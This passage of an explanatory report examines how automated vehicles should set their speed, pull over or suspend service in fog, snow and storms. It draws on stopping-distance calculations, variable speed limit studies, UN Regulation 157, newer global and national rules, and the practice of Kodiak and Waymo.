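Research on driving in general is more reassuring about slow vehicles. According to SWOV's *How do speed differences affect road safety*, older studies found a higher crash risk for drivers who were slower than average, but they included cars that were slow because they were manoeuvring. Newer studies leave those cars out and find extra risk only for faster drivers. Roads with larger speed differences do have more crashes, although SWOV says it is impossible to tell how many more. These findings are not specific to fog, where a driver has much less time to notice a slow vehicle ahead.

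Even in fog, an alert driver can usually avoid a slow-moving vehicle. A driver doing 82 km/h who comes up behind a vehicle doing 60 km/h needs to slow by only 22 km/h. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes on the wet road, the gap closes by about 14 metres of the 60 metres the driver can see. The table gives the distance needed for other combinations.

| Driver behind | Vehicle ahead at 60 km/h | Vehicle ahead stopped |
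|---|---|---|
| 82 km/h, wet road | 14 m | 100 m |
| 111 km/h, wet road | 47 m | 167 m |
| 111 km/h, packed snow | 72 m | 289 m |

In fog this thick, speeds on Interstate 77 had a standard deviation of about 15 km/h, so few drivers would go as fast as 111 km/h, which is two standard deviations above the average. Even a driver at that speed could avoid the slow vehicle on a wet road, though not on snow. If the driver took 2.5 seconds to react, the distance needed to avoid it on the wet road would rise to 61 metres, which is just too far. The AAA Foundation cites a study in which young novice drivers slowed least in fog and reacted slowest to hazards, so some drivers may well drive fast and react slowly.

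None of the drivers in the table could stop in time to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. Slowing to 60 km/h is therefore much less dangerous than stopping in the lane.

The spread of speeds also makes it hard to say what matching the traffic means. On Interstate 77 in clear weather, 49% of vehicles drove within the most common 16 km/h range of speeds. In fog with visibility of 47 to 76 metres, only 38% did, and the difference in average speed between the two lanes grew from 8 km/h to about 11 km/h. So a vehicle in the slower lane can drive well below the overall average without standing out much.

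### Signs that bring speeds together

If everyone slowed down together, a self-driving vehicle could drive at a safe speed without being much slower than the traffic. In October 2016, Virginia began using electronic speed limit signs on Interstate 77 to try to get drivers to do this. Gonzales and Fontaine (2018), in *Impacts of the I-77 Variable Speed Limit System*, explain that the state deliberately set limits above the safe stopping speed. Officials feared that if they posted the safe speed, only some drivers would obey and speeds would vary more. So they took the speeds drivers already chose and subtracted 8 km/h in fairly thick fog and 16 km/h in thicker fog.

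Many drivers still went much faster than the signs. These are average speeds near the foggiest point.

| Posted limit (km/h) | Average speed (km/h) | Difference (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 111 | 7 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 64 | 93 | 28 |
| 48 | 85 | 37 |

A self-driving lorry that obeyed the lowest limit would have driven 37 km/h slower than the average vehicle there. This may be partly because the system lowers limits gradually as drivers approach the thickest fog, so a sign sometimes shows a lower speed than the visibility at that point requires. Drivers seemed to slow down properly only after they had been in the fog for a while.

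The signs did have some effect. At a point beyond the densest fog, average speed in visibility of 110 to 151 metres fell from 91 to 83 km/h. Speeds there also varied less, but the later data were averages over several minutes, so they can't show whether individual vehicles drove at more similar speeds. The road had two low-visibility crashes in the first 11 months, compared with about ten per year previously. Crashes in fog are so concentrated on a few bad days that the drop could easily be luck.

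Other systems show how a badly chosen speed can increase the danger. On the A16 motorway in the Netherlands, signs showed 80 km/h when visibility was between 70 and 140 metres and 60 km/h when it was lower. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of A16 Motorway Fog-Signaling System with Respect to Driving Behavior* reports that the signs lowered speeds by 8 to 10 km/h overall. When visibility was below 35 metres, however, drivers averaged 60 km/h with the signs and only 29 km/h without them. Even an alert driver on dry asphalt can't stop within 35 metres at 60 km/h. Drivers seem to have treated the posted speed as safe.

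In Utah, a system on Interstate 215 cut the spread of speeds by 22%, but average speed rose by 15%. According to McCann and Fontaine's review, cautious drivers sped up while aggressive ones did not slow down. Gonzales and Fontaine note that the state also raised the speed limit in the year it introduced the system, which may account for some of the increase. In California, one area with a warning system had 242% more fog crashes, adjusted for the number of foggy days. The adjustment used visibility at the nearest airport, so it may not reflect conditions on the road.

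The Dutch and Utah results are evidence against treating uniform speed as a goal in itself. Speeds can become more uniform because careful drivers have sped up, and a self-driving vehicle that matched their speed would make the same mistake.

### Lights and warning messages

At night, a rear fog lamp roughly doubles the distance at which a following driver can see a slow vehicle. Lights that mark the lane instead of the vehicle may make drivers less likely to slow down, as on Interstate 64.

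A radio message can warn drivers about stopped cars before they can see them. In October 2023, smoke and fog led to crashes involving about 158 vehicles on Interstate 55 near New Orleans, which killed at least seven people, according to Fortune's *A ‘superfog’ near New Orleans caused a 158-car pileup* (2023). FOX 29's *Super fog triggers deadly pileup involving 158 vehicles on I-55* describes a driver who couldn't see the stopped cars ahead but noticed them on the car's GPS display and braked in time. Two or three seconds later, the driver heard one collision after another behind, as drivers who had no warning or missed it crashed.

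Kodiak's lorries now send such messages when they stop on the shoulder. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the alerts go to compatible cars from Chrysler, Jeep and other Stellantis brands, and to the Waze and Apple Maps apps. Drivers who receive the alerts slow by 17% on average, according to the supplier, HAAS Alert, as quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. From 82 km/h, that would shorten the stopping distance on a wet road from 100 to 74 metres, which is still more than the 60 metres drivers can see. But an alert also gives them time to slow further or change lanes before the lorry appears.

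The announced alerts cover lorries stopped on the shoulder, so they wouldn't warn drivers about a lorry moving slowly in its lane. Extending them to slow vehicles would deal more directly with the conflict between a safe speed and the speed of the traffic. After an icy pile-up in Texas, the NTSB's *Deficient Monitoring of Icy Roads, Speeding, Leads to I-35W Multi-Vehicle Crash* repeated the board's call for more connected-vehicle technology and recommended variable speed limit signs.

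Radar can also help a slow vehicle respond to traffic behind it. In UST Media, Wendel gives the range of Kodiak's radars as 300 metres and stresses their use for detecting vehicles that approach from the rear and sides. If a self-driving vehicle travelling at 71 km/h detects a car 200 metres behind it travelling at 111 km/h, the car will reach it in about 18 seconds. In that time, the self-driving vehicle can switch on its hazard lights or, if its own stopping distance allows, speed up a little.

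### Which premises decide the speed

On the wet motorway in the opening example, the three answers give speeds of 60, 105 and about 82 km/h. The table shows how the highest defensible speed depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Human sight sets the limit; reaction time 2.5 s | 50 |
| Human sight sets the limit; reaction time 1.5 s | 60 |
| Someone who sees 60 m of empty road may enter it | 71 |
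| Radar can tell whether the lane is blocked only within 70 m | 78 |
| The vehicle should not exceed average traffic speed | 82 |
| Radar detects every obstacle at 200 m and nobody enters the road | 105 (the speed limit) |

The sensor-based answer depends most on the distance at which the radar can detect whether the lane is blocked, which may be much less than 200 metres. If the vehicle can identify some dangerous objects only within 23 metres, as in the lidar example, even the careful human's speed is too high for it.

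Even if the radar is as good as supposed, other people might move into the vehicle's path without seeing it. It is reasonable to expect this on a motorway in thick fog, because drivers may be pulling out from the shoulder or walking away from crashed cars. To allow for them, a vehicle with such radar should keep to about 71 km/h.

At 71 km/h, the vehicle would be 11 km/h below the average speed of the traffic, less than one standard deviation, so it would not stand out much. To justify driving at 82 instead, someone would have to show that the risk of being hit from behind at 71 is greater than the risk to people ahead at 82. The calculations suggest that it isn't for alert drivers on a wet road. This is less certain on snow or among drivers who react slowly.

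The case for driving as slowly as 60 km/h is mainly legal, because this vehicle reacts a second faster than a person and can stop within the same 60 metres from 71 km/h. On a city street with a 50 km/h limit, all three answers would allow the vehicle to drive at the limit in this fog.

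## When to slow, when to stop and when not to set out

A vehicle that detects obstacles at 60 metres on a wet motorway can stop in time from 71 km/h. If its detection range falls to 20 metres, it has to slow to 39 km/h, and at 3 metres, about the best visibility in superfog, to 12 km/h. At that speed it can stop in time, but traffic behind may still hit it. On the same wet road, a driver doing 82 km/h needs 77 metres to avoid a vehicle doing 12 km/h, not much less than the 100 metres needed to avoid a stationary one.

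Developers have to decide in advance how poor visibility can get before the vehicle pulls off the road, and what forecast should keep it from setting out.

### From "heavy fog" to a number

These decisions make up the weather part of the operational design domain (ODD). A limit such as "no heavy rain" is hard to apply because people use "heavy" for very different amounts of rain. The industry safety consortium AVSC (2020) published ranges that developers can use to define such words.

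| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Light rain | Under 2.5 mm per hour |
| Moderate rain | 2.6–7.6 mm per hour |
| Heavy rain | Over 7.6 mm per hour |
| Heavy snow | Visibility under 500 m |
| Fog severity 3 | Visibility 244–805 m |
| Fog severity 4 | Visibility 61–244 m |
| Fog severity 5 | Visibility under 61 m |

On this scale, even the lighter rain in the Ingolstadt sensor tests, at 16 millimetres an hour, counts as heavy.

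Each fog grade covers too wide a range of visibility to set a speed. If a vehicle's detection range equals the visibility and the road is wet, it has to keep to 72 km/h at the low-visibility end of severity 4 but could stop in time from 150 km/h at the other end. Severity 5 includes both 60 metres of visibility, where the vehicle can still do 71 km/h, and superfog, where it can barely move. The snow grades depend only on visibility, and AVSC treats grip separately under road surface conditions.

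AVSC also sets a more useful condition, that the vehicle must be able to recognise or infer the limits of its ODD, if necessary from messages sent by the fleet's operations centre. A minimum friction coefficient of 0.3 would be a clear limit, but it would fail this condition if the vehicle could estimate friction only by braking hard.

The limit described to riders may differ from the one the software applies. AVSC notes that "moderate rain" in a public description can stand for how much the rain obscures the sensors, and the vehicle may not measure rainfall at all. Riders need a description in terms of weather so that they can guess whether a car will come, even though the software needs limits on detection range and grip.

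Sun angle is easier to plan for, because anyone can calculate it in advance. Around the equinoxes, the sun over San Francisco takes about 50 minutes to sink through the last 10 degrees above the horizon. A vehicle whose cameras cope badly with glare could avoid driving west during that time. The restriction has to depend on the direction of travel, or it would keep the vehicle off every street at sunset.

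Separate limits on detection range and friction can also permit a dangerous combination of the two. Suppose an ODD allows detection ranges down to 50 metres and friction coefficients down to 0.2, as on packed snow. A vehicle that reacts in half a second can safely travel at 65 km/h with a 50-metre range on a wet road, and at 97 km/h with a 200-metre range on packed snow, but at only 47 km/h with a 50-metre range on packed snow. A limit on the safe speed would account for this combination, because the safe speed depends on both range and friction.

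Several standards help developers write such limits. ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883 provide common lists of ODD attributes, including weather. The American UL 4600 covers the safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to use.

### A slower band, a margin and an exit

AVSC's framework sorts conditions into those in which the vehicle may drive and those in which it may not. It doesn't cover how the vehicle should behave as it gets close to the limit of the permitted conditions. The table gives an invented example for a wet motorway with a speed limit of 105 km/h, where the developer has decided that travelling below 60 km/h for long is too dangerous.

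| Detection range | Response |
|---|---|
| 123 m or more | Drive at the speed limit |
| 44–123 m | Slow as the range shrinks, from 105 to 60 km/h |
| Under 44 m | Keep slowing, and leave the motorway at the nearest safe place |
| Above 64 m again for ten minutes | Resume the trip |

The gap between 44 and 64 metres keeps the vehicle from repeatedly leaving the road and setting off again, which small errors in its range estimate could cause if it used 44 metres for both decisions. Suppose the estimate has a typical error of 15%, or nearly 7 metres at a true range of 44. The 64-metre threshold is three typical errors higher, so if the errors are normally distributed, only about one reading in 740 would wrongly exceed it. The ten-minute wait is for patchy fog, in which the range really improves but soon gets worse again.

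A change in the weather can also suddenly make a safe gap between vehicles unsafe, as Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* explains. By the RSS formula, a vehicle following another at 80 km/h on a dry road might need a gap of 21 metres. If both drive onto packed snow, where the one ahead can brake at 3 metres per second squared and the one behind at only 2, the gap has to be 52 metres.

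Slowing down fixes this quickly. At 70 km/h, the vehicle behind needs only 22 metres, and braking gently at 1 metre per second squared slows it to that speed in less than three seconds, so it is at risk only for that time. The Fraunhofer researchers calculate how much braking the vehicle must still have available and how soon it must be safe again. If it can't meet those thresholds, it should begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, the procedure that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

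The vehicle also needs somewhere to go when it reaches a limit. At each motorway exit, its software can check whether the detection range is forecast to stay above 44 metres until the next exit. If exits are 10 kilometres apart and the vehicle averages 80 km/h, the forecast must cover the next seven and a half minutes. If the forecast is doubtful, leaving early is usually better than reaching the limit between exits. A lorry also needs an exit with room to park.

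### Slowing, pulling over or handing over

Slowing is usually the best first response, because the vehicle can keep moving until it reaches an exit. It works less well on ice. On a 5-degree descent with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a vehicle has almost no net braking force and needs more than 120 metres to stop from 20 km/h. No useful speed is safe on such a hill, so the vehicle has to avoid it.

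Stopping in a foggy motorway lane can be the worst choice. Suppose a driver on a wet road can see 60 metres ahead and is doing 82 km/h, a typical speed in such fog. If a stationary vehicle appears in the lane, the driver travels 34 metres before braking and is still doing about 64 km/h on impact. On a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, another vehicle arrives every 3.6 seconds on average. Each driver has to swerve to avoid a collision, and only some will manage it.

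Driving slowly to the shoulder is often better than stopping at once, even in very thick fog. At 12 km/h, the vehicle covers 100 metres in half a minute. It should stop in the lane only if the way ahead is blocked or if it can no longer detect where the road goes.

Stopping on the shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but still risky. Drivers who can't see the lane markings may drift onto the shoulder, and passengers may get out and walk into traffic. Warning messages like the ones Kodiak's lorries send reach only some of the drivers behind. A car park or a side street is a much better place to wait for the fog to clear.

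Handing over to a person helps only if that person can drive more safely than the system. Suppose a car is travelling at 105 km/h because its radar detects obstacles at 200 metres, and it hands control to a driver who can see only 60 metres. The driver should be travelling at no more than 60 km/h. The car should slow to that speed before the driver takes over, which takes about six seconds when braking at 2 metres per second squared.

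Driverless taxis and lorries have no driver to hand over to. Remote staff can help choose a place to stop, but they see the road through the vehicle's own cameras, so fog hides the same things from them.

### The rule that ties speed to detection range

The clearest legal link between weather and speed is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. A driver must stay available to take over, so the regulation doesn't cover driverless taxis. It defines the maximum operational speed as the highest speed at which the system may be active, given the current weather and the current state of its sensors.

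Manufacturers must declare how far ahead the system can detect a target, and the declared range limits the top speed. The first two columns below come from the regulation. The third is the highest speed from which a vehicle could stop within that range on packed snow, calculated with the earlier formula and a reaction time of half a second.

| Top speed (km/h) | Minimum detection range (m) | Safe speed on packed snow with that range (km/h) |
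|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 45 |
| 80 | 60 | 52 |
| 100 | 90 | 64 |
| 130 | 150 | 84 |

The regulation bases these distances on braking at 5 metres per second squared. They leave the system about half a second to react at 80 km/h and above, and about 1.1 seconds at 60 km/h.

A car can't always achieve that range or that braking, for example on slippery roads. To be approved, the system has to lower its maximum speed in such conditions to suit its actual detection range and braking ability, so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. This amounts to the stopping-distance rule. If fog cut the detection range of a 130 km/h system to 50 metres on a road with normal grip, its maximum speed under the table would be 70 km/h.

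The limit depends on the sensors, not human eyesight, but the system must also obey local traffic law, such as Germany's speed cap for thick fog.

One weakness is that the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system "can reliably recognise a target" without specifying how often it must succeed. In the Delft simulations, requiring 99% success instead of 50% cut the range by more than half.

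### Handover and stopping under Regulation 157

The regulation also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, handing control back to the driver or refusing to switch on. Bad weather during a trip counts as an unplanned event, so the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects that it can't continue.

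If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. It should then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h, the car would travel 278 metres during the wait and another 96 while braking. The system may slow down during those 10 seconds, and in fog it would have to, or it would drive much farther than it can see.

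When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to request a driver takeover early enough that the car could stop before reaching the event. A manufacturer could treat a fog bank reported by other vehicles the same way. At 100 km/h, the request would have to come at least 374 metres before the edge of the fog.

The minimum risk manoeuvre must end where the system can reduce the risk most. Only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may travel faster than 60 km/h. Slower systems without this ability may stop in their own lane, which could leave a car standing in fog.

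The rules for changing lanes could also keep a car in the wrong lane. If the system detects nothing behind, it has to assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors. In an ordinary lane, it must assume that this vehicle is travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. A car doing 60 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit would need a rear detection range of at least 113 metres to move to a slower lane.

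For the hard shoulder, the assumed speed is at most 80 km/h, and the same car would need only about 13 metres. When fog is expected, the car should therefore move to the lane next to the shoulder while its rear sensors still have a long range.

### The new global rules

The newer UN rules cover automated driving much more broadly but contain fewer numbers. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers until countries write it into their own laws.

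The companion regulation, which the United Nations has provisionally numbered 185, is still pending and could take effect at the end of January 2027.

The draft global regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Its requirements for driving are general. For example, the system must not cause a collision. It must also perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

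This is a deliberate choice. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. The approach suits vehicles with very different sensors, for which one table of distances might not work. But outsiders will find the result harder to check. Anyone can compare a 46-metre detection range with a 60 km/h limit, while a safety case for driving in fog may run to hundreds of pages that only the approval authority reads.

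The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), commenting on NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), welcomed the requirement to specify an ODD and recommended that NHTSA adopt it. AAMVA also wanted stronger provisions to keep vehicles within the conditions for which their makers had validated them.

### Regional and national rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. As adopted in 2022, its technical annex requires manufacturers to set their own measurable limits for the operational design domain (ODD), and lists rain, snow, fog and light among the conditions a vehicle may have to recognise. The vehicle must anticipate leaving its ODD and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary.

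China's representative told the UN working group that the country's national rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. The mandatory standard, GB 44721, appeared on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a person who is supposed to take over does not, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. In fog, this would make a car less likely to stop in a live lane.

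Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In thick fog, this is a much higher standard than matching the average driver, who usually drives too fast to stop in time. A vehicle with poor sensors could still meet the standard by driving more slowly than a careful person would, or by staying parked.

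California's deployment rules, as first adopted in 2018, require a manufacturer to disclose its operational design domain (ODD) and certify that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside it. The rules list snow, fog, black ice and wet roads among the conditions to consider, and the manufacturer must either identify those in which its vehicles can't operate reliably or explain how the vehicles would safely stop driving themselves. The state doesn't set a visual range below which the vehicles must stop.

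### Kodiak's lorries

According to CCJ, Kodiak's lorries slow down for rain, fog, smoke, sand and wind but stop for snow and ice. Wendel said that no sensor can really help a vehicle drive in snow and ice. That is reasonable where grip is the problem, because a radar that detects a stopped car at 200 metres doesn't shorten the braking distance.

The stopping-distance formula allows 68 km/h on packed snow with a range of 100 metres, so stopping for all snow is stricter than the formula requires. But that speed is safe only if the lorry has an accurate estimate of how slippery the snow is.

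Kodiak relies first on forecasts, which it also uses to reroute lorries. On the road, it judges the surface with cameras and Bridgestone tyre sensors. When CCJ described the system, the lorries still carried a safety operator, who occasionally took over when the weather became too hazardous.

Scott Mackaro of Vaisala, which sells road weather data, told CCJ that long-distance lorries find it harder to avoid bad weather than city robotaxis do. A robotaxi may have another car from its fleet less than a kilometre ahead, reporting the conditions. Lorries may be 80 to 160 kilometres apart, with several thunderstorms between them, and the first lorry of the day has no other lorry ahead to report conditions.

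Mackaro's company proposes putting sensors every 10 kilometres along the road between Houston and Dallas. The sensors could detect ice from rain that fell hours earlier, which a forecast of clear skies would not show, but they could miss a fog bank a few hundred metres long.

### Waymo in snow

In 2025, a Waymo spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that the company would treat snowfall as a cautious driver would, and pause if the weather was beyond what its technology could handle. Around the same time, Boston's city council asked Waymo whether a driverless car might set out in unsafe conditions. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company had not yet validated fully driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground.

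By October 2025, Waymo had described software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from a normal road surface. When the system detects less traction, it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking. Each car shares what it detects with the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo said it would expand service with clear guidelines on when cars operate, based on local conditions.

PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) describes footage of Waymo's cars the following winter, in snow and slush in Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. In Philadelphia, the cars still had a person at the wheel. Waymo was working out where to drop riders off when a snowbank blocks the kerb. A rider can tap a button to move the car ahead to a clearer spot.

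This footage is evidence that the cars can drive on some snowy streets, but it doesn't show how often a person had to step in. None of these statements gives a snow depth, visual range or friction coefficient at which the cars stop.

Operators may also decide late whether to change or suspend service. In January 2026, forecasters expected up to an inch (2.5 centimetres) of ice in Atlanta, and officials asked drivers to stay off the roads from Saturday evening. AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026) reports that Waymo had made no changes by Friday afternoon but said it would adjust its operations accordingly. May Mobility, whose vehicles there carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if necessary.

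### Waymo's suspensions in November 2026

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service twice in November 2026, both times because of storms and flooding, not fog. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports that heavy rain and local flooding led it to stop on 18 November. Several cars had already caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

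*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record's online incident register, reports that the pause began at about 11 a.m. One car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. That probably meant fewer cars got stuck, but the company still waited too long to stop the rest.

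Five days later, Waymo stopped service before the worst weather arrived. On Sunday 22 November, it announced a pause from 4 a.m. on Monday. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company's reasons: forecasts of a severe atmospheric river, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and the mayor thanked Waymo for the decision.

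The two suspensions are weak evidence about how the cars see in fog, because a car may detect floodwater easily without being able to measure its depth. But fog and floods call for similar planning, since an operator that waits until its cars reach their limits will have some of them in places where they can't usefully stop.

### What caution costs

A car that stops for safety may block an ambulance or leave a passenger on a wet street at night. If rain cuts a ride short, as has happened with some Tesla rides, the passenger may be worse off than if the ride had never begun. According to AJC, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stranded many Waymo cars and added to gridlock. Weather didn't cause that power cut, but a storm can also bring down power lines, just when emergency vehicles need clear roads.

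A fleet of self-driving cars is more likely to stop at about the same time than the same number of human drivers. Cars with the same sensors and software may all reach the same limit within minutes of each other, whereas people stop at different times because their cars and their tolerance for risk vary.

An operator can avoid this by withdrawing cars gradually. If a typical ride takes 15 minutes and the drive back to the depot takes another 15, the operator has to stop accepting rides half an hour before it expects conditions to reach the limit. Fog drifting at 5 metres per second moves 9 kilometres in that time, so the operator needs measurements from well outside the area it serves.

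Suspending service doesn't always reduce crashes, because some passengers will travel anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who lose their ride travel in a human-driven car instead. Suspension then reduces expected crashes only if the robotaxi's crash risk in that weather is more than 60% of a human driver's. If officials ask people to stay at home and only 20 of the 100 still travel, the threshold falls to 20%. Waymo's injury-crash rate over all weather is about 18% of the human rate, but it could be much higher in storms.

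This comparison leaves out the harm that stuck cars do to everyone else. Counting that harm makes the case for suspending service stronger. The comparison also favours suspension when officials are asking people not to travel, as they were in San Francisco on 23 November. The case is weaker on an ordinary foggy morning, when most people will go to work regardless.

Delaying a lorry's trip often costs much less than recovering the lorry if it gets stranded. Suppose a two-hour delay costs $200, and recovering a lorry stranded between exits costs $4,000. The operator should delay the trip if the chance of stranding is above 5% and waiting would remove it. If a stranded lorry might also cause a pile-up, the threshold should be far lower. At a 1% chance of stranding, setting out costs less on average than waiting, counting only delay and recovery, but an operator that sent out 100 lorries in such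 conditions would expect one to be stranded in the fog.
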